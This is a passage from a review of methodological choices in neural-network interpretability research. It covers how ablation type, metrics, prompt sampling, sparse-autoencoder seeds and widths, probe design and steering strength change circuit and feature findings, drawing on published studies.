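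The replacement value is harder to settle, because mean and resample ablation have different weaknesses. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validates its circuits with mean ablation but acknowledges earlier objections that averages can put the model in an unnatural state, affect measured performance unpredictably, and remove variation the model relies on. It also notes that patching between paired prompts misses any part of a circuit whose activations differ from pair to pair but not within a pair. For example, if both prompts in each pair use the same sentence template, a head that reads the template will look unimportant even if the model needs it.

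### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87 percent of the full model's logit gap between the right and the wrong name. To get this figure, they ran the model on clean prompts and replaced every head outside the circuit with its mean over prompts containing three unrelated names. They also ablated the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit did not use them. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and changed the test:

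- Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially. With position-specific ablation, the median was well above 100 percent, which means that the circuit alone preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for components but not for connections.
- Ablating at every position lowered the score consistently.
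- Scores were higher when the right answer was the second name in the sentence than when it was the first.
- Using more prompts to compute the mean raised the score steadily.

The implausible scores above 100 percent are awkward because one of them came from the test that best matched how Wang and colleagues had described their circuit, in terms of connections and positions. Miller and colleagues think such results would have made the original team less confident and might have led it to include different connections.

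Testing whole components instead of connections does not always shift the score in the same direction, so an analyst cannot correct for this choice with a fixed adjustment. On the copying task that Makou and colleagues used, testing whole components gave accuracy up to 85 percentage points higher. For the IOI circuit, testing connections gave the higher score. The two studies used different tasks and metrics, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

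Even the order of two arithmetic steps matters. Let $M(x)$ be the full model's logit gap on prompt $x$, and $F(x)$ the gap with only the circuit intact. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps over all prompts and then divided:

$$R_{\text{average first}} = 100 \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[F(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[M(x)]}.$$

An analyst could also compute a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages:

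$$R_{\text{divide first}} = 100 \times \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{F(x)}{M(x)}\right].$$

Suppose there are only two prompts. On the first, the full model's gap is 4 and the circuit's is 3, so the circuit recovers 75 percent. On the second, the full model's gap in favor of the right name is only 0.2 and the circuit's is 1, so the circuit recovers 500 percent. Averaging the gaps before dividing gives 2/2.1, or 95 percent, while averaging the two percentages gives 287.5 percent.

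The two formulas weight the prompts differently. Averaging first weights each prompt's percentage by the full model's gap on that prompt, so the second prompt counts for only 0.2/4.2 of the total, or about 5 percent. Dividing first gives it half the total weight, so prompts on which the model is nearly undecided can dominate the result. On the real IOI prompts, Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores by dividing first. The formulas estimate different quantities, and an analyst should choose between them before computing either.

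The circuit's scores vary widely between prompts, which neither average shows. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that overshoots on some prompts and fails on others can still average close to 100 percent. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

Two other published circuits were also sensitive to the ablation method. One completes Python docstrings in a four-layer model, and it scored much better under connection-level ablation with mean values than with resample values. The other recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball in Pythia 2.8B. Mean-ablating the whole model reduces accuracy to chance, about a third. Resample-ablating it inserts activations from an athlete in a different sport, which pushes the model towards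 a wrong answer and reduces accuracy to zero. The circuit also scored zero under resample ablation. The original study aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found the full circuit, so this result does not refute it.

More recent models show the same problem. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) evaluated docstring circuits with resample ablation, then retested them with mean ablation. Accuracy under mean ablation was 0.00 for a 64-connection circuit in Gemma-3-1B and for a 512-connection circuit in Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 for a 512-connection circuit in Llama-3.2-1B. *Circuit Condensation* notes that these results are consistent with sensitivity to the ablation method rising as more of the network is ablated.

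That would also explain why some findings hold up well. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied how a model picks up "off-by-one" addition, in which every answer is one too high. Ablating a set of heads made the model return to ordinary sums on every problem, whether the ablation used zeros, means or a replacement specific to each problem. This experiment removed only selected heads. A faithfulness test usually removes nearly everything except the circuit, so the replacement value should matter more there.

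### Seven choices around the ablation

The remaining choices are the metric, the prompts and the method for finding the circuit. One metric, KL divergence, measures how much the model's whole distribution over possible next words has changed.

| Axis | Levels | What speaks for each |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Logit difference, probability, KL divergence, accuracy | Logit difference ignores a component that raises both names equally. Probability is easy to interpret. KL divergence covers every possible answer. Accuracy suits claims about getting the task right. |
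| Order of averaging | Average first, divide first | Averaging first is stable when some gaps are near zero. Dividing first counts every prompt equally. |
| Corrupted prompts | Swapped names, unrelated names, altered template, random noise | Swapped names isolate which name is the answer. Unrelated names remove both original names. An altered template tests dependence on wording. Noise works when no matching prompt exists. |
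| Discovery algorithm | One-by-one removal, gradient estimates, learned masks | Removal measures each effect directly. Gradients are much faster. Masks select many connections jointly. |
| Size threshold | Fixed number of connections, score cut-off, loss budget | A fixed number makes overlaps comparable. A cut-off lets the size follow the scores. A loss budget makes performance comparable. |
| Prompt template | One template, several templates, paraphrases | One template gives a narrow, clean claim. Several templates or paraphrases test a broader one. |
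| Data sample | One sample, fresh samples, bootstrap samples | One sample is cheap. Fresh samples show how results vary with new prompts. Bootstrap samples need no new prompts. |

The most detailed early test of how the choice of metric and corruption method affects activation patching results is Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). They ran models on corrupted prompts, restored clean activations in one place at a time, and measured how much of the original answer came back. They corrupted the prompts either by adding random noise to the model's representation of the key words or by replacing those words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

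The choice of corruption changed a well-known result about factual recall. Earlier work had used noise and concluded that MLPs in the early and middle layers retrieve facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found the expected peak around layer 16 with noise, but it was hardly visible with word replacement. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. In some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacement produced more concentrated effects than noise.

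For IOI, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in 500 prompts and counted a head as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the metric, replacement identified one of the three main "name mover" heads, which copy the answer to the output, and noise identified none. Noise identified one of the two heads that detect the repeated name, and replacement missed both. Every head identified in these tests belonged to the published circuit, but both methods missed a large part of it.

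There is some evidence that noise damages the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changed which name was right, but the heads still clearly favored one name. With noise, they split their attention almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally steer the name movers away from the wrong name. This brought back the full logit gap after replacement but only about half of it after noise.

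The choice of metric can reverse a conclusion. Zhang and Nanda compared the MLP effects at the last token of the subject with those at its middle tokens. With noise corruption, the last token had 1.74 times the effect of the middle ones when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference, so the two metrics disagreed about which position mattered more. With token replacement, the ratios were 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference, so the metrics agreed on the direction but not on the size.

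Probability can also hide components that lower the score of the right answer, such as two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the correct name. After replacement, the correct name's probability was only 0.03, so restoring either head could reduce it by at most 0.03. Under the two-standard-deviation rule, a head counted only if its effect was below −0.027. Probability missed one of the two heads, whose effect was −0.022, but logit difference identified it. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the correct name's probability was only 0.0005, and probability missed both heads.

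Two smaller choices also made a difference:

- Corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John" let almost every technique find all three name movers. Different corruptions remove different information, so each traces a different part of the computation.
- Restoring several adjacent layers together produced peaks 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as adding up the effects of restoring each layer alone. Joint restoration measures what the layers do together and cannot support a claim about one of them.

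Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words rather than adding noise where possible, and using logit difference rather than probability. If they are right, the options in each choice are not equivalent, so an audit of an older paper should include the weaker ones, but a multiverse meant for inference should not give them equal weight. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives further practical advice on choosing a metric and on what patching can show about a circuit.

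### From scores to a circuit

Analysts must also choose a discovery algorithm. ACDC tests connections one by one, whereas edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all their effects at once. EAP multiplies each change in activation by the gradient of the metric, which measures how sensitive the metric is to a small change at that point. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the clean and corrupted prompts, because a single gradient can be misleading when the network responds nonlinearly. The analyst then needs a rule for turning scores into a circuit, such as keeping the highest-scoring connections.

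After the search, the analyst must still decide which graph to report. Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds from each of their models. The core circuit is a small set of components that still gives the right prediction when all other candidates are ablated. The extended support graph adds the components that carry information into and out of that circuit. The pruning graph takes components from a learned ranking, with a limit on how much the loss may rise. All three are reasonable to study, and a head can appear in the extended graph but not in the core circuit without the two results contradicting each other.

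Random variation between runs is another source of choice. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each discovery method with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. Sometimes the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on new prompts. In one group of such pairs, evaluated with zero ablation, it did worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points. That average covers only pairs that faithfulness ranked wrongly, so it is not the usual loss from relying on the score. But because the score can misrank circuits, running a search many times and publishing the most faithful circuit is a choice that belongs in the multiverse.

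Researchers often leave these choices to software defaults. In its own experiments, *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for circuit discovery, normally uses logit difference, 256 prompts for discovery and another 256 for evaluation, a sparsity setting of 0.3, and one random seed. These defaults are sensible, but if two teams both use them, their results will agree partly because they share the same settings.

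### How much circuits vary from sample to sample

The most systematic study of such variation is by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They treat a circuit as an estimate from data, which should therefore come with a measure of uncertainty. Their score for a connection $e$ on a clean prompt $x$ with corrupted version $x'$ is

$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x)),$$

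where $M_e(x)$ is what the connection carries on prompt $x$, and $Y$ is the output metric. The score is the change in the output when this one connection carries its value from the corrupted prompt and the input stays the same. A discovery method averages the scores over many prompts and then selects connections.

Méloux and colleagues first computed the scores exactly in GPT-2 small, on IOI and Greater-Than, a task where the model must complete a date range with a later year. The standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's approximate scores, it often exceeded the mean. They conclude that a connection's importance varies with the prompt.

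An average can be reliable even when scores vary between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5 percent of the mean. But the method then has to include or exclude each connection, and a small error in the average can change that decision when the score is borderline. Méloux and colleagues also identify averaging and selection as the steps that turn small fluctuations into different circuits.

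To see how much the circuits changed, they ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They added a third task, subject–verb agreement, and generated 100 bootstrap samples for each combination of model and task. A bootstrap sample draws prompts from the original data set with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. Separately, they paraphrased the prompts for IOI and Greater-Than. Circuit error, in the table below, is the proportion of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

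| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, paraphrase | Error, bootstrap | Error, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | – | 0.08 | – |
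| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | – | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | – | 0.75 | – |
| Mean | 0.561 | 0.799 | 0.440 | 0.150 |

The mean Jaccard overlap was 0.561 under bootstrap resampling and 0.799 under paraphrasing, but these means cover different sets of tasks. On the five combinations that have both measurements, the bootstrap mean is about 0.43, so the gap there is larger than the gap between the overall means.

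The IOI rows are hard to interpret because the circuits also differ in quality. The Llama circuits from bootstrap samples disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of prompts, while those from paraphrased prompts did so on less than a fifth. Greater-Than is a fairer comparison because the errors are similar in both conditions, and the bootstrap circuits still overlap much less.

In a third condition, Méloux and colleagues generated new data sets of the same kind and found a mean overlap of 0.790, compared with 0.561 for the bootstrap samples. The two figures should be closer, because bootstrap samples are meant to imitate the variation between fresh samples of the same size. The fresh data sets may have been larger or easier, or the repeated prompts in the bootstrap samples may have affected the circuit search. Until someone tests these explanations, 0.561 is not a reliable estimate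 of how much a circuit would change with new prompts.

### Very small circuits and the 0.8 bar

Changing the method can reduce the overlap further. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations that varied the estimator, the way of combining scores across prompts, and the replacement value. They measured each circuit's overlap with the median circuit of the seven. For Llama Instruct, the lowest overlap was 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on IOI. They conclude that the different estimators do not converge on one circuit.

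These fractions come from small counts. On Greater-Than, one circuit had 10 connections and the median circuit had 28. An overlap of 0.086 corresponds to 3 shared connections out of 35 in total. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the overlap would have been only 0.36 (10/28). The IOI figure of 0.071 corresponds to 1 shared connection out of 14.

When two circuits differ greatly in size, their overlap score can be close to zero even if the larger contains all of the smaller. For IOI in the base Llama model, one configuration returned a circuit of 448 connections, whose overlap with the 7-connection median circuit was only 0.016. That is 7/448, so the larger circuit contained all 7 connections. An analyst who compares circuits of different sizes should also report how much of the smaller circuit lies inside the larger.

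The seven IOI circuits for Llama Instruct had between 3 and 12 connections, and their answers differed from the full model's on 69 to 82 percent of prompts. Five of them, spanning that full range of sizes, had the same error, 0.69. This suggests that the ablated network behaved much the same whichever few connections it kept. Comparing these circuits with random ones of the same size, or with an empty one, would show whether the selected connections had any effect.

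Low overlap between such circuits is therefore weak evidence that the model has several mechanisms for IOI. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* counts two different circuits as evidence of non-uniqueness only if both keep nearly all of the full model's performance, and these keep far less. They would also fail an admission rule based on faithfulness. The results do show that this family of methods, with these settings, can produce very different circuits for the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues similarly measured instability, which could come from limited data or crude approximations, and do not claim to have proved that no unique circuit exists.

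Some connections recur across methods. In a broader experiment on the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied several choices together and obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of them. The most common connection, from a late MLP to the output, appeared in 92 percent of the circuits, and the fiftieth most common appeared in 49 percent. Jaccard overlap gives a connection that appears almost every time the same weight as one that appears once, so the average overlap can be low even when a core set of connections recurs consistently. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most of the repeated runs.

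Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose, as a minimum standard, calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of their eight combinations of model and task, subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, meets this standard. In the comparison of methods, the usual circuit for that combination was a single connection, so any two such circuits are either identical or have no connection in common.

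The 0.8 threshold is very strict for small circuits. If two circuits have $n$ connections each and differ in $k$ of them, their overlap is $(n-k)/(n+k)$. Two six-connection circuits that differ in one connection have an overlap of 5/7, or about 0.71. Two circuits that differ in one connection need at least ten connections each for their overlap to exceed 0.8.

The same threshold is too easy for very large circuits to meet. Two circuits that each keep a random 90 percent of a large network's connections share about 81 percent of the network's connections and together cover about 99 percent. Their expected overlap, the ratio of these two figures, is about 0.82, although neither circuit contains any information about the task. A stability figure should come with the circuit's size, its error and the overlap expected by chance.

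High overlap is possible in practice. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, repeated its circuit search with three random seeds and different subsets of prompts. The circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0 and were equally faithful at each size. Three runs give only three pairs to compare, while 100 bootstrap samples give 4,950. The stability check in *CircuitKIT* also uses three resamples, which is enough to reveal a very unstable circuit but not to establish that a circuit is stable enough.

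## Analysis choices in studies of features, probes and steering

In studies of what a network represents, the analyst's choices often affect which objects there are to study, as well as what the study finds. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) exist only once someone has trained it, and a probe depends on the prompts and labels used to fit it. An attention head, by contrast, has a fixed place in the network, so two analysts who disagree about a head are at least discussing the same object.

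| Stage | Axes | Example levels |
|---|---|---|
| Training a dictionary | Width, sparsity, architecture, seed, training data, layer | 16,000 or 131,000 features; 50 or 500 active at once |
| Comparing dictionaries | Matching rule | Similar directions, similar activations, similar effects |
| Choosing a feature | Selection score | Correlation with the behaviour, probe weight, gradient |
| Fitting a probe | Layer, token position, classifier, prompt template | Last position or an average over positions; linear or flexible classifier |
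| Steering | Strength, what to hold equal, position | Equal size or equal effect; every position or only some |

Researchers have tested the dictionary axes much more thoroughly than the probe axes.

### Retraining the dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) isolated the effect of the random seed by training two SAEs on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. Both had about 32,000 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairing that gave the highest average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones).

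An SAE stores two vectors per feature. The encoder vector determines when the feature fires, and the decoder vector is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if both vectors matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, 42 percent of the features were shared. When they compared SAEs trained from nine seeds, about 35 percent of one SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared 30 percent of their features.

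Many of the unmatched features, which appeared in only one seed, had accurate descriptions, although features that recurred across seeds were easier to describe on average. One SAE had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but the feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. So a claim that "the model has a feature for X" can hold with one seed and fail with another, even when the feature is easy to interpret.

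Overlap between seeds fell as the dictionary grew and as more features could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with a penalty on total activation agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ strongest features. Very small dictionaries can be much more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a 15-feature SAE on sentences with five seeds, and 93.3 percent of the features matched on average.

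The width of an SAE also changes what its features mean. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. They added a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one reconstructed activations better. An improvement meant the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, while a worse reconstruction meant it duplicated something already there. They found both kinds of feature, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

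Features can also split or merge as the dictionary grows. Earlier work had found a feature for base64 text, a way of encoding data as characters, that split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. As an example of merging, suppose a small SAE has three features for colours and three for shapes, so it represents a blue square with two active features. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with just one. Because training favours fewer active features, the larger SAE may have a "blue square" feature and none for "blue". To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE broke an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

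Seeds and widths need different treatment in a multiverse. There is no theoretical reason to prefer one seed over another, so seeds are equivalent in Del Giudice and Gangestad's sense, and an analyst can average over them. Widths give different levels of detail, so a claim that the network has no feature for "blue" should name the width or hold at every width tested. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several widths and use the one that suits the task. This is sensible for exploration, but choosing the width after seeing which one supports the claim is another researcher degree of freedom.

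The closest thing to a full multiverse over dictionaries is the grid of 90 SAEs in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The grid crosses three language models with five architectures and six levels of sparsity, with widths near 16,000 and one layer per model. Wang, Hu and colleagues used it to test whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also the better one for steering about 65 percent of the time.

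The correlation varied considerably around that average. It was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active features, and −0.22 for those with about 520. By architecture, it was 0.42 for JumpReLU and −0.20 for Gated. Both negative values are well within the range expected by chance, so they do not establish that the link reverses in some SAEs. The grid does give reasonable evidence that the link is strongest in very sparse SAEs.

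### When two features count as the same

Every comparison between dictionaries needs a rule for matching their features, because the numbering of features is arbitrary and shuffling it leaves the SAE's function unchanged. The matching rule is itself an axis of the multiverse, with several parts.

How the analyst pairs the features seems to matter little. One method gives each feature its own partner, while another lets several features share the same nearest neighbour. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared the two and found that their sets of matched features overlapped by 0.978. Paulo and Belrose also got almost the same share of matched features with either method.

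The similarity threshold needs more care. Leask and colleagues chose a cosine threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma after exploratory analysis, so a pair with a cosine of 0.5 would count as similar in Gemma but not in GPT-2. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a feature stable if it has a match of at least 0.7 in every other seed, and unstable if it has no such match in any. It leaves out features that match in only some seeds. This gives two clean groups for training a classifier, but a multiverse analysis should also report the excluded features, because their status depends on the seed.

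A more basic choice is what to compare. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) followed an SAE with 2,048 features through training and found that decoder directions barely distinguished one stage from another. Even the random starting directions matched the final ones with an average cosine of 0.895. The paper therefore matches features by when they fire. It says the cosines are high because the directions move little during training and because a large dictionary always contains a close match. The second reason does not hold at this size. Among 2,048 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction has an expected cosine of only about 0.12.

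High cosines are therefore most misleading when two dictionaries share a starting point. This matters in practice because many researchers use Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Paulo and Belrose learned from its developers that every SAE in it started from the same seed, and they suspect that this explains some earlier success in matching features across layers.

Some conclusions hold under different rules for matching features. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared methods for training dictionaries on CLIP, a model of images and text. It matched features across three seeds twice, once by decoder direction and once by how strongly each feature fired on 50,000 images. The two rules ranked the methods identically on all three measures of consistency. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) instead tests whether ablating matched features changes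 the output in the same way. On the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper suggests reporting that share beside the share with a high cosine similarity. The effect on the output is more relevant to a claim about what a feature does.

Sometimes the analyst can avoid matching features across SAEs. *SALVE* (2025) trained ten SAEs on one image classifier from different starting weights and got ten different sets of features. It then repeated an intervention with each SAE to see which image classes were most robust to it, and concluded that the differences between classes did not come from one particular set of starting weights. The results were directly comparable because the classes were the same for every SAE. Many claims about features can be tested in a similar way. For example, an analyst can check in each SAE separately whether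 *some* feature fires on legal citations and affects the output when ablated.

### Pruning a graph of features

Dictionary features are also the nodes of attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt. The features come from a transcoder, a dictionary trained to approximate the network's MLPs. The full graph is too large to read, so the analyst prunes it to the strongest influences.

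*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) pruned the same graphs with nine combinations of thresholds, using 50 factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B and 20 in Llama-3.2-1B. Overlap between two pruned versions of a graph averaged 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. Parekh deliberately chose contrasting settings, such as strict on nodes but lenient on connections, so these figures probably overstate the disagreement between typical analysts. However, they may understate it in another respect, because Parekh did not vary the transcoder, and a different one could change the nodes themselves.

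Parekh keeps the connections that survive every setting. In Gemma, this core carried about 81 percent of the graph's total influence. In a patching test on 20 prompts, the core's nodes produced 57 percent of the shift that all the nodes produced together, compared with 20 percent for random nodes and about 5 percent for nodes with similar influence. The core therefore doesn't just pick out the strongest nodes. But its size depends on the settings tried, since each additional setting can only remove connections. Parekh labels connections that survive fewer than half of the settings "noise", but a weak connection can be real.

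### Choosing which features to study

A dictionary contains thousands of features, so the analyst needs a score to pick out a few. Many scores are observational, meaning they rank features by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour across ordinary prompts. Researchers then often ablate or steer the chosen features. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether observational scores predict the effects of these interventions.

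In one example, Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An observational method selected 39 features for this kind of task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403.

Even unlimited observational data can fail to show which internal values affect a model's output. Suppose two internal values are always equal on ordinary prompts, but the output depends only on the second. The first value predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it alone has no effect. Ordinary prompts can't reveal this, because the two values never differ on them.

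Guo and colleagues instead estimate the effect of an intervention from the model's gradient:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right].$$

Here $H$ is the network's activations, $\Delta(H)$ is the change the intervention makes to them, and $F$ is the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer. As in edge attribution patching, the predicted effect is the change multiplied by the gradient $\nabla F(H)$ and averaged over prompts. Each prompt needs only one backward pass.

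They tested this on eleven tasks in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model. When ablating a single feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the effect's direction in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model. A linear probe was right in only 17 to 35 percent, which is below chance partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. For steering, the gradient usually predicted the sign correctly up to the feature's highest observed activation, but at five times that strength it was very inaccurate for most features.

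Guo and colleagues also found that ablating features selected by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than ablating features selected by correlation or probe weight. This is a good reason to use gradients when the goal is to change the output, but it doesn't show that those features best explain what the network represents, since a feature can encode something faithfully without affecting the answer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) similarly distinguishes features that mainly track the input from features that mainly affect the output.

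The selection score can also change a broader conclusion. Wang, Hu and colleagues repeated their comparison using only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. Steering improved by an average of 52.5 percent over the best existing selection method, and the correlation between interpretability and steering fell from 0.298 to about zero. Anyone citing the original correlation should therefore also say how the features were chosen.

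### Four choices in every probe

Token position also mattered in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Their main probe read only the last position in the prompt. For about a third of the features that an observational method had selected in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the gradient showed an ablation effect but the probe predicted almost none. Nearly all of these features never fired at the last position and acted earlier in the prompt. Probes that averaged over positions mostly avoided this problem but still overstated the effects.

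The set of prompts can change what a probe learns. When Guo and colleagues pooled prompts with different answers and lengths, most of the typical probe weight reflected differences between those groups. They therefore compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length. If the template starts every prompt with the same words, a probe also cannot show whether the model uses those words, because probes learn from variation.

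The case for varying the layer and classifier rests more on argument than on measurement. A property may be easy to read in one layer and hard to read in another, so a claim about a particular layer should keep that layer fixed. A flexible classifier may work out the property itself from simpler information, in which case its success is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to separate what a representation contains from what the probe has learned. A multiverse with several classifiers needs such a control for each. Otherwise, adding more flexible classifiers could raise the share of positive results without adding evidence about the network.

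### How hard to steer

A steering coefficient sets how much of a feature's direction the researcher adds to the activations, so its relative size depends on how large those activations are. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports that the average activation size at the steered layers was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A coefficient of 10 is therefore substantial in Llama but negligible in Qwen.

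Steering strength can also change what a feature appears to represent. One Qwen feature seemed, from the text that activated it most, to represent a chatbot's disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5 percent of Qwen's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer, and at a coefficient of 1,000 none did. At 500, the answers instead sounded like a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority were fully coherent. A Gemma feature showed a cleaner change, from disclaimers to a collective "we". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no further coherent switch. Most features may not behave this way, but Qwen's text had already degraded at the strengths that changed its style, so the screen could easily have missed some that do.

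The effect also depends on direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features together and found that 7 of 72 answers filled up with placeholder text. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount did this in only 6 of 2,400 answers. Standard checks for repetition and length missed other damage, detecting no degeneration even where the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. A multiverse analysis should therefore also vary the measure of coherence.

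An analyst who compares two interventions also has to account for their strength, because the more effective one may simply be larger. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the dictionary fixed and changed only the code, which is the set of strengths assigned to the dictionary's features. One code came from the SAE's encoder, and they obtained the other by refitting the strengths with no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

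They then moved a group of features between runs on a singular and a plural sentence. A transfer succeeded if the model switched its preference between "is" and "are". To compare the two codes fairly, they rescaled the refitted intervention in one of three ways:

- Total size makes the whole change to the activations equally large under both codes.
- Size by position does the same separately at each position in the prompt.
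- Output effect makes both interventions change the model's next-word probabilities by the same amount, measured by KL divergence.

On 304 new inputs in Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder's code produced 175 successful transfers. When total size was held equal, the refitted code lost 11 of these and gained one on another input. When output effect was held equal, the two codes gave the same decision on every input, and the average difference in effect fell from 0.181 to 0.021 logits. Depending on which quantity is held equal, an analyst could conclude that the codes differ slightly or that they agree on every decision.

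The best control varied between tests. On 24 sentences that tested the choice between "himself" and "herself", matching size by position gave the smallest average difference, 0.012, compared with 0.047 for matching output effect and 0.085 for matching total size. This small subset has no confidence intervals, and it used a different model from the Llama test.

Some of the agreement found after matching output effects also comes from the matching itself, because the next-word probabilities include the two answers being compared. When Zhang and colleagues left those two words out of the calculation, the Llama result was still close, but the refitted code lost two transfers. On the gender sentences, the difference between the codes became larger than with no rescaling. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the method as a diagnostic for remaining disagreement. A multiverse analysis should report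 each control separately, since each holds a different quantity equal.

Some inputs cannot be matched within the allowed range of strengths. In a harder test with codes built to differ, matching succeeded for 478 of 504 inputs in Gemma-2-9B but for only 16 of 40 in the gender task. The unmatched inputs tended to have larger differences, so leaving them out makes the codes look more alike than they are.

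### A specification curve for networks and brains

Researchers have already applied specification curves to claims that a neural network represents images the way a brain region does. These claims rest on representational similarity analysis, which builds a table of how differently the brain region responds to each pair of images and a matching table for the network. If the tables are similar, the brain region and the network treat the same images as alike.

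In *How Robust Are fMRI- and EEG-Based Representational Similarity Analysis?*, Sen Sarma, Boruah and Srivastava (2025) first tested the brain data alone. They used fMRI, which tracks blood flow, and EEG, which records voltages on the scalp.

| | fMRI | EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Choices varied | Scaling within runs (3), overall scaling (4), standardising (2), blood-flow model (2), outline of the brain region (7) | Electrode group (5), number of image sequences held out for testing (10), time window (5) |
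| Specifications | 336 | 250 |
| Participants | 1 | 5 |
| Significant results | 126 of 335 alternatives to the original | 250 of 250 |

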